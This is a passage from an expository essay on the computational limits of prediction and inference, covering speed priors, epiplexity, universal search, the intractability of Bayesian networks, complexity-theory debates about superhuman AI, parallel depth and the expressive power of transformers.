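where D grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Solomonoff's rule has a similar bound in which D stays below a fixed number. The price of computability is therefore modest on this measure, since the logarithm only doubles between a thousand observations and a million. On a sequence with no randomness, S_Kt makes a number of mistakes that grows at most logarithmically. An earlier method by Vladimir Vovk also predicts sources that are easy to compute, but the user has to fix the permitted running time in advance, and S_Kt needs no such choice.

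For S_Fast, Filan and colleagues prove the logarithmic bound only for sequences that a deterministic program generates in polynomial time. A program that reproduces n random coin flips generally has to contain about n bits, and S_Fast penalizes each of those bits twice. For such data, their method of proof gives a bound that grows in proportion to n, which is too weak to be useful. They suspect that S_Fast lacks the stronger guarantee, but they left the question open.

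The prior S_Kt has the better guarantee but, as far as anyone has shown, takes much longer to approximate than S_Fast. Filan and colleagues show how to approximate S_Fast in a number of steps exponential in the length of the data, and S_Kt in a doubly exponential number, where the exponent itself grows exponentially. If the data come from a deterministic polynomial-time program, S_Fast takes only polynomial time and S_Kt takes exponential time.

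Neither prior has a polynomial-time approximation that works for all data. Suppose S_Kt had one. Then a simple program could output, at each step, the bit to which the predictor assigns lower probability. This program would run in polynomial time, so the predictor should make only logarithmically many mistakes on its output. But the predictor would be wrong about every bit, which is a contradiction. A similar argument works for S_Fast. A predictor that succeeds on every polynomial-time sequence therefore can't itself run in polynomial time, whatever machine runs it.

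### Whether the data come from a fast process

In these formulas, t is the number of steps on a fixed reference machine, so faster hardware doesn't change the weights or the prediction. It changes only how many phases the predictor completes before it has to answer.

A speed prior, however, contains an assumption about where data come from. Under S_Kt, all the data that no program can produce within t steps have a combined probability of at most 1/t. Schmidhuber starts from a postulate of this form and defends it by supposing that a deterministic machine generates our observations. He thinks it plausible that such a machine would be short of resources, because some things are much harder to compute than others.

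Schmidhuber takes the idea literally and draws predictions about physics from it. He predicts that the probability of the universe lasting 2ⁿ times longer than it already has is at most 2⁻ⁿ. He also predicts that apparently random events, such as the decay of neutrons, follow a fast pseudo-random generator that nobody has found, and that large quantum computers will not work well because they would require too much computation. He acknowledges that there is no evidence of hidden regularity in physical randomness and suggests that few people have looked. Without such evidence, the postulate is a conjecture about physics and a weak reason to adopt the prior.

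The number of steps a reference machine needs to simulate a natural process can also be a poor measure of how long the process takes. The molecules in a litre of air all move at once, but a program that simulates them one by one might need 10²³ steps for each moment. A speed prior therefore treats the process as slow, although it happens quickly.

A predictor that uses S_Kt can be wrong by any fixed factor about how fast the world is and still keep its guarantee, because Kt grows only with the logarithm of running time. Making a program 10²³ times slower adds about 76 to its Kt value, and for a deterministic source the loss bound then rises by only about 106 mistakes, however long the data run. But if a process needs twice as many steps for each further bit, its Kt value rises by one with every observation. The guarantee is then lost, and the predictor may never learn the source.

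### What a limited observer can learn

The limit can also apply to the observer, with no assumption about the speed of the source. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much of a data set is structure and how much is noise for an observer with a fixed number of steps. They consider every program that can, within T steps, give the probability of any possible data set and also generate samples. From these they choose the program P that minimises

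|P| + the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using P.

The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure the observer can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what looks random to that observer.

A cryptographic generator can stretch a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits. In Shannon's information theory, the output contains only 256 bits of information, because the seed determines the rest. Finzi and colleagues prove that for any observer restricted to polynomial time, the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much looks like noise, is nearly as large as the output itself, and the epiplexity, which measures how much structure the observer can learn, is close to a small constant. An observer with unlimited steps could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds and find the one that produced the output. A machine a thousand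 times faster would help only as much as shortening the seed by about 10 bits. The theorem assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved.

A small budget can also give an observer more structure to learn. In Conway's Game of Life, a few rules determine how a grid of cells changes. An observer with enough steps only needs to apply these rules, while one with fewer steps does better to learn the shapes that emerge, such as "gliders" that travel across the grid, and how they interact. The total description never gets longer as the budget grows, but the proportions of structure and noise in it can change.

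For real data, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. One estimate is the area between a model's loss curve, which records its prediction error during training, and the curve's final level. They measure the budget in FLOPs (arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part), so it is again an amount of work rather than time. The estimates are upper bounds or proxies, and the theory behind them is incomplete. The strongest existence result shows epiplexity growing with the logarithm of the data's size, much more slowly than it appears to grow in some natural data. They also caution that a data set can have high epiplexity without being useful for a particular task.

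The result also depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to investors with limited computation, gives the example of a program that simulates market crises. A risk model can learn a good deal from the program's output, but if it also receives the program's code, it may have almost nothing left to learn from the output.

### Searching for a solution that can be checked

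Nobody can check a prediction in advance, which makes prediction harder in one respect than many other problems, such as finding a proof, a route through a maze or a program that passes certain tests. For those problems, a machine can try candidates until one works. Levin showed in 1973 that a single procedure, universal search, solves every problem with checkable answers of this kind almost as fast as the best program for it, if one ignores a constant factor.

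The procedure can use the same phases as before. In phase i it runs each program p of up to i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, including the time to check the result, and stops when a check succeeds. Suppose A and B, with the same lengths and running times as before, are now programs that would each solve a problem. The search reaches B's solution in phase 25, five phases before A would have finished. If no valid program is the beginning of another, all the programs in phase i together take at most 2^i steps, and all the earlier phases together take at most another 2^i.

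Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, state the resulting bound as

T_U ≤ 2^ℓ(A) × T_A,

where T_A is the time that solver A needs, ℓ(A) is its length in bits, and T_U is the time that universal search needs. The exact factor also includes a small allowance for repeated and simulated steps. The logarithm of the right-hand side is A's Kt cost, so Kt cost measures how long a program takes to find and run.

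The factor 2^ℓ(A) doesn't depend on the size of the problem. If A needs eight times as long when the input doubles, the bound for universal search also grows eightfold. That makes the method optimal in the sense theorists often use, but the factor can be astronomically large, and AIXItl has the same factor. Schmidhuber describes a later search method by Hutter that cuts the multiplying factor to barely more than 1 by searching for proofs about how fast programs run, but this adds a fixed delay that may also be huge. He says that both search methods "may be viewed as academic exercises" because they ignore enormous constants.

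Search also gives a better reason for discounting slow programs than Schmidhuber's conjecture about physics. Suppose a searcher picks a program at random, runs it to the end, checks the result, and repeats this until one succeeds. If it picks programs in proportion to their weight alone, the expected total time can be infinite, because rare programs run so long that they dominate the average. Achille and Soatto show that if it picks them in proportion to their weight divided by their running time, the expected total time is the successful program's running time divided by its weight, which matches universal search. These are the weights of S_Kt, justified here because they make search efficient. But the searcher has to know or estimate the running times beforehand.

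### Learning as a saving of time

A universal searcher can solve checkable problems without training, since it will eventually find any solution that exists, but training can shorten the search. Solomonoff pointed out in the 1980s that experience with earlier problems allows a shorter encoding of useful programs. If a routine has helped many times, the searcher can give it a short code. Every program that uses the routine then becomes shorter, so the search reaches it earlier.

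Schmidhuber tested the idea with the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, a program that stores its solutions and lets later candidate programs call or edit them. He first had it learn to write any number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s, which took about 0.3 days on a personal computer. Reusing what it had found helped it produce, within a few more days, a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. He checked the solution on up to 30 disks, which take more than a billion moves. Both are toy problems, but earlier learning programs had failed on the Towers of Hanoi with far fewer disks.

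Achille and Soatto, of Amazon Web Services, quantify the saving. They treat a language model as a system that generates chains of thought at random, some more probable than others. To compare such a system with an ordinary program, they need a measure of time that accounts for the probability of success. For example, a program searching for an n-bit password might guess the first k bits at random and try every combination of the rest. It finishes in 2^(n−k) steps, but only with a probability of 2^(−k). Dividing the steps by the probability gives 2ⁿ for any k, the same as for a program that tries every password. Achille and Soatto call this ratio "proper time", and they prove that a deterministic search can reach the solution in at most about twice that many steps.

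Let h be a solution that takes T steps and has probability ν(h) under the model. Its proper time is

T / ν(h) = T × 2^ℓ(h), where ℓ(h) = −log₂ ν(h).

Training on data D changes the probability of h and so reduces ℓ(h) to ℓ(h|D). The steps T cancel when we divide the time before training by the time after it, leaving

log₂(speed-up) = ℓ(h) − ℓ(h|D) = I(h : D).

The quantity on the right is the information that the data and the solution share, measured as the number of bits by which the data shorten the solution's description. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that the proof is simple algebra once proper time is defined, but the result is useful because it puts learning and hardware on the same scale.

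Suppose that the right solver for a problem is 40 bits long and runs in one microsecond. Universal search needs up to 2⁴⁰ microseconds, or 12.7 days, to find it. If the searcher has learned 20 of the 40 bits from earlier problems, the search takes about a second. A machine 1,000 times faster that has learned nothing takes 18 minutes, about the same saving as learning 10 bits. Achille and Soatto similarly note that a hint of 10 useful bits in a prompt, only a few tokens, can shorten a search by a factor of about 1,000. The savings from learning and speed multiply, since learning reduces the number of steps and faster hardware reduces the time per step. But every 10 bits added to the solver's length cancel a thousandfold gain in speed. For a 60-bit solver, universal search needs up to 36,500 years on the first machine and 36.5 years on the faster one.

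The comparison favors learning in one respect, because the theorem counts only the computation used in the search, not in training. Training is worth the extra computation if the searcher will face many related problems, but perhaps not if it will face only one.

There is also a limit to how much training can speed up the search. If a process q generates both the training data and the new problem, the log of the speed-up can't exceed K(q), the length of the shortest description of that process. With a 15-bit process, no amount of data can speed up the search more than about 33,000 times. A search that starts from nothing would soon find a 15-bit regularity by itself, so knowing it in advance saves little time, even though we usually expect simple worlds to be easier to learn about. Training saves the most time when the world contains many facts that are useful and hard to guess.

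Achille and Soatto think that human text comes from a process of this richer kind. They assume a version of Hilberg's law, which says that the information shared by two neighbouring stretches of n tokens grows as n^β, with β about 0.8 for natural language. For a solution of T tokens and a much larger number n of training tokens, the log of the speed-up is then proportional to

T^β − β × T / n^(1−β).

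Achille and Soatto offer this as a theoretical explanation for the measured returns to longer reasoning in language models. For a solution of 10,000 tokens, the formula gives about half of the maximum log speed-up after 100,000 training tokens, and 95% after ten billion. They suggest that 100,000 tokens would be about enough, but this seems to be a mistake. Under their rule, training data grows as T^(1/(1−β)), which is the fifth power of T when β is 0.8, but they give the exponent as 1.25. They do say that their figure is far too low for a model trained from scratch.

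### Solving problems without learning anything

If the value of training lies in the time it saves, a system with unlimited time has no reason to learn. Achille and Soatto warn that very large models with abundant computation could enter a "savant" regime, in which they solve problems by brute force and acquire no reasoning strategies that carry over to new ones. In the 40-bit example, a searcher has to learn about 20 bits if its limit is one second but none if its limit is 13 days, and it would score equally well in both cases on a test that ignored time. Achille and Soatto therefore propose subtracting a time penalty from the reward during training, so that a model gains by finding short solutions.

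The size of the penalty depends on the task. In his article for general readers, *Intelligence isn’t about parameter count. It’s about time*, Soatto puts the relevant timescale at centuries for scientific discovery and milliseconds for algorithmic trading, and concludes that no single scale marks where the savant regime begins. He also claims that, beyond a certain complexity, models do better on benchmarks while showing less insight.

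The theorem supports a weaker claim, because it gives only the minimum a system must learn to meet a time limit. A model with time to spare may still learn more. Achille and Soatto's curve of the decline is a sketch of the theory, not a plot of measurements. Brute force is also practical only for problems with short solutions. Universal search would take up to 10⁵⁴ seconds to find a 200-bit solver that runs in a microsecond, so any system that succeeds on problems of that size must have learned a great deal, however large its time budget. The warning is more convincing as advice about testing, because a score that ignores time doesn't show whether a system learned the solution or searched for it.

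All of these results require a checker that recognises a correct solution. Achille and Soatto call this restriction "admittedly narrow" and note that most real problems also involve uncertainty that only data can reduce. The checker's speed also limits the search. If testing a candidate drug takes six months, testing 2²⁰ candidates one at a time takes about half a million years, and a faster processor hardly helps. Pure prediction has no checker. Programs A and B both reproduce the data, and if they predict different next bits, the predictor has to wait for the actual bit to see which is right.

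## The computational difficulty of Bayesian inference

Solomonoff's predictor weighs every possible program because it assumes almost nothing about the source of its data. A doctor or an engineer usually starts with a model of which variables matter and how they depend on each other. Everything in such a model is computable, and Bayes' rule determines what to conclude from it, but the calculation can still take more steps than any machine could finish.

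Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H in the light of evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a test for it comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. The probability that a patient is sick and tests positive is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, and the probability that a patient is healthy and tests positive is 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. P(E), the total probability of a positive result, is the sum of the two, 0.0585, so a patient who tests positive has about a 15% chance (0.009 / 0.0585) of having the disease.

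The difficulty comes from computing P(E), which is a sum over every combination of unobserved facts that could have led to the evidence. Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations, so with n variables the sum has up to 2ⁿ terms. A machine that adds a billion terms a second could finish the sum for 30 variables in about a second, but for 100 variables, which give 1.3 × 10³⁰ terms, it would need about 40 trillion years.

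### Puzzles inside probability models

A full table of probabilities for n variables would also have 2ⁿ entries, too many to write down for a large model. A Bayesian network, or belief network, replaces it with many small tables. The network is a diagram with arrows from each variable to the ones it directly influences. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the matching entries, one from each table, gives the probability of any combination of values for all the variables. If no variable has more than three parents, a network of 100 variables needs at most 800 numbers.

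Shimony (1994), in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard*, studied how hard it is to find the most probable explanation, meaning the most likely setting of all the unobserved variables together. This task is NP-hard even when the network's description grows only in proportion to n.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly (in polynomial time) check a proof that the answer is yes, as it can check a completed timetable or sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-hard problem, and most complexity theorists believe none exists, but this belief, known as P ≠ NP, remains unproved.

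Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in belief networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this is because a network can encode a logic puzzle. For example, Ann, Bob and Carol each toss a coin to decide whether to come to dinner. The host insists that Ann or Bob comes, that Ann comes only if Carol does, and that Bob and Carol don't both come. The network has a variable for each guest, one for each rule, and a final one that is true if all the rules hold. Two of the eight possible guest lists obey the rules (Ann with Carol, and Bob alone), so the final variable is true with probability 2/8.

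If a host picks a guest list at random from 200 people, and each rule about who can attend mentions three of them, the probability that the list satisfies every rule is above zero exactly when an acceptable list exists. Deciding whether one exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem. A program that could quickly calculate exact probabilities in any Bayesian network could therefore quickly solve this problem and every other problem in NP.

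Multiplying the exact probability, 2/8, by the eight possible lists also gives the number of acceptable lists, which is two. Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that counting is intractable even for very restricted kinds of rules, including some for which a program can tell in linear time whether any solution exists. For most of these restricted kinds, even estimating the count is intractable.

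An estimate would often be good enough for a doctor, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that computing an estimate with guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard, whether the guarantee is relative or absolute. A relative guarantee keeps the estimate within some factor of the true probability. If the true probability is zero, the estimate must be zero too, so it would reveal whether an acceptable guest list exists. An absolute guarantee keeps the estimate within a fixed distance of the true probability, and according to the textbook section *Probabilistic Inference*, the problem is NP-hard for any distance below 0.5. Someone who answers "0.5" to every question is never off by more than 0.5, so in general no quick method can guarantee anything better than that useless answer. Randomised algorithms can't quickly provide such guarantees either, unless they can solve every NP problem quickly,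 which Huggins notes that complexity theorists don't expect.

These are all worst-case results. If P ≠ NP, every algorithm for the general problem is slow on some networks, but a particular hospital's network might not be one of them.

### What a faster machine buys

If a calculation with n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, a machine 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more variables in the same time. The length of a solver in universal search is limited in the same way.

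Inference in many networks doesn't require the full sum. Suppose a model covers the weather on 1,000 successive days, and rain on each day depends only on the day before. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible histories, but a program can calculate the probability of rain on each day from the probability for the day before, which it can then discard. Each day takes about four multiplications, so all 1,000 days take about 4,000.

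Treewidth measures how far a network is from allowing this. As the program works through a network, it has to keep some variables in play together, with a table row for every combination of their values. If the largest such group contains w + 1 variables when the program takes them in the best possible order, the network has treewidth w. (Before measuring it, one links any two parents of the same variable, because the table for that variable involves both.) The calculation then takes roughly

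n × 2^(w+1)

steps. The weather chain has a treewidth of 1. A network of 1,000 variables with a treewidth of 10 takes about 2 million steps, or two milliseconds at 10⁹ steps a second.

The following table shows the largest problem that each machine could finish in an hour by these formulas, ignoring memory.

| | 10⁹ steps a second | 10¹² steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| Variables, if the program must sum all 2ⁿ terms | 41 | 51 |
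| Variables, if treewidth is 10 | 1.8 billion | 1.8 trillion |
| Treewidth, if there are 1,000 variables | 30 | 40 |

Extra speed therefore helps a lot in extending a sparse network but hardly at all in handling a more tangled one. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) proved in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that no algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks can run in polynomial time on those of large treewidth, unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. That hypothesis, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, says that satisfiability takes exponentially many steps to solve. The proof doesn't rule out efficient algorithms that exploit some other special feature of a network.

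Engineers commonly try to keep treewidth low by giving each variable few parents, which helps but isn't enough. In a model of a 100 × 100 pixel picture where each pixel depends on its neighbours above and to the left, no pixel has more than two parents, but the treewidth is still about 100, so the largest table would have around 2¹⁰¹ rows.

### Estimating by simulation

A program can also avoid the sum by sampling. It runs the model forwards, tossing a weighted coin for each variable once it has settled the parents, until it has one complete imaginary patient. After k independent runs, the fraction of patients with a certain disease is an estimate of its probability p, with a typical error of

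√(p(1 − p) / k).

If p is 0.5, 100 runs give an error of about 5 percentage points, and 10,000 runs give an error of half a point. Doing 100 times as much computation therefore reduces the error by a factor of 10, and a machine 1,000 times faster reduces it by a factor of about 32 in the same time. The number of variables affects how long each run takes, but not how many runs the program needs for a given accuracy.

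Simulating patients works well until there is evidence to account for. The simplest way to account for a patient's symptoms is to discard every run in which the imaginary patient has different ones. If only one patient in a million has that combination, a million runs leave about one to learn from. Twenty independent findings, each present in half of all patients, are enough to make a combination that rare, and every ten more multiply the number of runs needed by about a thousand. The amount of computation therefore grows exponentially again, this time with the number of observations.

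Better samplers direct their runs toward the evidence, but they can still need too many samples when probabilities are small. *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) describes an exponential increase in the number of samples, for instance by a factor of 2ⁿ in a network of n variables. Even deciding whether the required number is finite is NP-hard, because it is finite only if the probability isn't zero.

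Dagum and Luby (1997) give the most encouraging result in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*. Their hardness theorem applies to networks whose tables may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. For networks without such extremes, they found a fast sampling method with a guarantee on relative error. The method depends on how much a variable's parents can change its probabilities. If flu raises the chance of a cough from 0.1 to 0.8, the ratio is 8, which is harmless. In the dinner network, the guests determine whether a rule holds, so its probability jumps from 0 to 1 and no finite ratio covers the change. Huggins concludes that determinism makes inference hard. But the ratios multiply across observations, so ten observations with a ratio of 8 each can have the same effect as one with a ratio of a billion.

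The benefit also depends on the question. Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi, in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities*, showed that finding or even approximating the most probable explanation stays NP-hard for networks without extreme probabilities. A program might therefore quickly estimate the chance of each disease but be unable to find the most likely combination of diseases.

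*On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* finds that several other popular ways of relaxing the problem bring no provable gain in efficiency. The exception is allowing an estimate to be off by some factor and to fail occasionally, but even this is provably easier only for a machine with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP question in one step.

### Deciding from one sample

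Choosing what to do often takes much less accuracy than stating a probability. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, consider a driver who must take either a bridge or a tunnel to the airport. The driver imagines k versions of the day's traffic, each drawn from the correct probabilities given the evidence, and picks the route that wins in most of them. Let p be the probability that the better bet turns out to be right, and q the probability that most of the samples favour it. The driver then chooses correctly with probability

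qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

If p is 0.9, a driver who imagines one version is right 82% of the time, against 90% for one who knows the exact probabilities. Averaged over all values of p between 0.5 and 1, a blind guess is right 50% of the time, one sample gives 67%, three give 70%, and unlimited samples give 75%. The first sample therefore provides two-thirds of the improvement over guessing that unlimited samples would give.

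Because samples take time, a thinker with many decisions to make may do better by taking very few for each. Vul and colleagues find that when a wrong choice loses as much as a correct one gains, one sample is best if acting takes less than ten times as long as drawing a sample. They propose this as an explanation of how people behave. When people are asked how long a cake will bake in total if it has been in the oven for 45 minutes, their median answer is close to the ideal Bayesian one, but individual answers vary as if each person had drawn a sample or two. People also seem to use more samples when more is at stake. Across 25 earlier experiments, the correlation between the stakes and the apparent number of samples was 0.61.

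The calculation treats every mistake as equally bad. A disaster with a 1% probability will be missing from a single sample 99 times out of 100, so someone choosing a route past an unstable cliff should imagine more than one journey. Statisticians cited by Vul and colleagues recommend at least 2,500 samples when rare events matter.

A more serious limitation is the assumption that the driver can already draw samples from the right distribution. Suppose we observe that all the rules hold in the dinner network and want one sample of who came. Any correct sample is a guest list that satisfies every rule, so producing one means solving the puzzle. If that takes 2ⁿ steps, inference is still slow even when one sample is enough.

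### What follows for minds and for AI

Cognitive scientists who model people as Bayesian reasoners know that exact inference is intractable, and often say that the brain only approximates it. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) argue that this defense is mathematically unfounded. For the most probable explanation, it is NP-hard to find a setting of the variables whose probability is close to the highest. It is also NP-hard to find one whose probability is at least q, for any q between 0 and 1.

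Modellers' approximate programs often run fast and perform well. Kwisthout and colleagues argue that this happens only on a subset of inputs for which the problem is tractable, while the theory is meant to cover all inputs. They recommend that modellers state this restriction openly. If a domain has low treewidth, for instance, even the exact calculation is feasible.

This argument seems right, and it applies to machines as much as to brains. An AI system that reasons well about medicine must exploit some structure in medicine, and a faster processor won't provide that structure where it is missing. If P ≠ NP, no machine can do perfect Bayesian inference on every model it might meet. But the argument doesn't limit how well a brain or a machine can do in domains that have the right structure, and Kwisthout and colleagues say they expect Bayesian models to be useful.

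*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a pseudonymous computer scientist, criticises Yudkowsky's claim that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. The author argues that the frames may not contain enough information. Even if they do, the author adds, the inference requires a series of steps, and a system can skip steps only by reusing knowledge it acquired earlier. The author compares the task to NP-hard problems, but admits that the comparison is loose and that discovering gravity, given enough data, might take only linear time.

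The post therefore establishes that there is a minimum number of steps but doesn't estimate it, so we can't tell whether a fast machine would need a second or a century. One commenter accepted that multiplication also has theoretical speed limits, but doubted that all of humanity could multiply faster than a ZX81, a home computer from 1981. Another pointed to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and thought it could master almost any similar game in an afternoon. The post's author wrote elsewhere in the discussion that several million games of Go are a lot of processing. Both can be right, since a fast machine can do a lot of processing in an afternoon.

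Some writers go further and argue from complexity theory that AI can't get far ahead of people. Ramez Naam argued that if the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design only a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. (Doubling the designer's ability raises the achievable level by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, which is 70% of 2.) The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could do better by copying itself. Naam's calculation also assumes fixed computing resources, although a capable system could acquire more.

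Gwern's main objection is that complexity theorems concern exact solutions to the worst cases of general problems, which people rarely need. Finding the shortest tour through a list of cities is NP-hard, yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. This doesn't contradict Kwisthout and colleagues, because distances on a map obey geometric rules that make good approximation possible. If the distances can be arbitrary, no fast method can guarantee a tour even within 1,000 times the shortest length, unless P = NP. The example therefore supports Gwern only to the extent that the problems an AI has to solve also have structure that makes good approximation possible.

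The essay quotes a simpler reply from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which doesn't depend on what the problems are like. If P ≠ NP, the limit plausibly applies to human brains as well as to computers. To surpass us, a machine only needs better rules of thumb than ours, not an efficient way to solve NP-hard problems. The hardness of these problems therefore doesn't imply that machines can't exceed the human level.

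The essay is less convincing where it suggests that thousands or millions of times more computing power can overcome the exponential growth in computation. For the full sum of 2ⁿ terms, a million times the power lets us handle only 20 more variables. Gwern then has to rely on the claim that small advantages can have large effects, which the essay illustrates with chess. In 2016 the program Komodo had a rating of 3358, against a peak of 2882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If we ignore draws, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches, although neither Komodo nor Carlsen can search chess to the end. How far small advantages add up in science or business is an empirical question that the hardness theorems don't answer.

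## Thinking that can be done in parallel and thinking that cannot

A machine that does 10¹² steps a second may have a single processor of that speed, or a million processors that each do a million steps a second. For universal search, the difference hardly matters. If one of the slower processors takes 12.7 days to find a 40-bit solver, a million of them need about a second, because each can try its share of the programs independently. But when most steps need the results of earlier ones, most of the million processors sit idle. The time needed to reach an answer therefore depends on the computation's total work and its serial depth (the longest chain of steps that must be done in order), as well as on the machine's total number of operations per second.

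### Brent's bound

Write W for the work, D for the serial depth and P for the number of processors, each of which does one step per unit of time. Brent's theorem, as Blelloch and Maggs, in *Parallel Algorithms*, present it, says that the time needed is at most about

W/P + D.

The proof sorts the steps into levels. Level 1 contains the steps that need only the input, level 2 those that also need a result from level 1, and so on up to level D. Steps on the same level don't depend on each other, so the processors can run them at the same time. A level with l steps takes l/P units of time, rounded up, which is less than l/P + 1. Adding up the times for the D levels gives the bound.

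Brent proved a slightly sharper bound, D + (W − D)/P, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974). In the accountant's office, a tax return has a work of 30 minutes and a depth of 11 minutes, so five clerks need at most 14.8 minutes. They take 14, four for the receipts and ten for the form. Every schedule takes at least W/P and at least D, so the bound is never more than twice the best possible time.

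Two computations can each require 10¹² steps of work, while one has a depth of 10³ and the other a depth of 10¹¹. With a million processors, the first takes about 10⁶ units of time and the second about 10¹¹. Adding more processors would not meaningfully speed up the second.

| Machine | Time at depth 10³ | Time at depth 10¹¹ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 processor | 10¹² | 10¹² |
| 10 processors | about 10¹¹ | at most 1.9 × 10¹¹ |
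| 10⁶ processors | about 10⁶ | about 10¹¹ |
| 10⁹ processors | at most 2,000 | about 10¹¹ |
| 1 processor, a million times faster | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |

The machines in the third and last rows can perform the same total number of operations per unit of time, but the single fast processor finishes the deep computation 100,000 times sooner, because on average only ten of the million slow processors are busy. Blelloch and Maggs call the ratio W/D the parallelism of an algorithm. It is roughly the number of processors the algorithm can use, which is a billion for the first computation and ten for the second.

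Real machines do worse than the bound, because Brent ignored the time that processors spend fetching data and passing results to each other.

Depth depends on the method, and a cleverer method may have less of it. Adding up a million numbers with a running total takes 999,999 additions in a row. If processors add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, they do the same number of additions in 20 rounds. Pairing also works for the chain of 1,000 days' weather in the previous section, even though each day's probability depends on the day before. A program can repeatedly combine the probability tables of neighbouring days in pairs and reach the last day in ten rounds, though this takes about twice as many multiplications.

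### Problems that may have no shortcut

Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, ask whether every problem with a feasible sequential solution also has a feasible, highly parallel one. Problems with feasible sequential solutions form the class P, which one processor can solve in polynomial time. Those with feasible, highly parallel solutions form the class NC, for which the number of processors may grow polynomially with the problem's size n, but the time may grow only as a power of log n. Sorting is in NC. With n² processors, a program can compare every pair of n items at once, count how many items are smaller than each one, and use those counts to put the items in order, all in time proportional to log n.

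The circuit value problem is the standard candidate for a problem outside NC. The input is a diagram of AND, OR and NOT gates, with a value of true or false on each input wire, and the task is to find the last gate's output. One processor can work through the gates in order, so the problem is in P. Many processors can evaluate a wide, shallow circuit layer by layer, but they have to wait for each other in a circuit where each gate feeds the next.

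The problem is important because a programmer can turn any polynomial-time program into a circuit. The first layers of gates compute the machine's state after one step, the next layers compute its state after two, and so on, like the chain of states sₙ in Turing's machine. This translation is highly parallel because the same pattern of gates repeats for every step. A highly parallel way to evaluate every circuit would therefore yield a highly parallel way to solve every problem in P. Theorists call a problem in P with this property P-complete.

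Nobody has proved that any problem in P lies outside NC, so the existence of inherently serial problems is a conjecture. The evidence for it is that people have long failed to find a highly parallel method for any P-complete problem. Greenlaw and colleagues list such problems from graph theory, logic, geometry, games and other fields, and a highly parallel method for any one of them would give a method for all the others. The known general techniques for running sequential programs in parallel are not fast enough, and the fast ones work only in some cases. Greenlaw and colleagues therefore describe P-complete problems as "probably" inherently sequential.

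Even if the belief is correct, such problems can still benefit greatly from parallel hardware. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight rules give a cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. Predicting a cell a million rows later is thought to require going through the rows in order, which gives a depth of about 10⁶. But about 10¹² cells can affect the result, so a million processors can finish in at most about two million units of time, while a single processor would need about a trillion. If P and NC differ, no feasible number of processors can bring the time down to a power of the logarithm of a million, such as 20², or 400 units.

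### What a transformer can work out in one pass

Most language models are transformers, which send text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens of a prompt at the same time, which suits parallel hardware. A longer prompt takes more computation but passes through the same number of layers. A model that must answer immediately makes only one pass through the layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer that answers immediately, even one with ideal weights, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve at every input size, with a number of gates that grows only polynomially and with some gates that can take a majority vote.

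Suppose a prompt describes five different cups in a row, lists n swaps and asks for the final order. Most theorists doubt that TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer correctly for every n. Yet the problem is easy to solve in parallel, because a program can combine the swaps in pairs, as in the weather example. Allowing only one pass through a fixed number of layers is therefore much more restrictive than requiring a problem to be in NC.

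The theorem concerns lists of unlimited length, so it doesn't imply that a model will fail at any particular length. A thousand swaps, for example, need only about ten rounds of pairing, which might fit into the layers of a large model.

It also assumes limited precision. For a prompt of n tokens, each number inside the transformer may have at most a constant times log n bits, and log₂ n is about 20 for a million tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal chose this limit because it is just enough to record a token's position and to average evenly over the whole text. Other ways of modelling transformers lead to the same conclusion. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

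### Writing as a way of taking more steps

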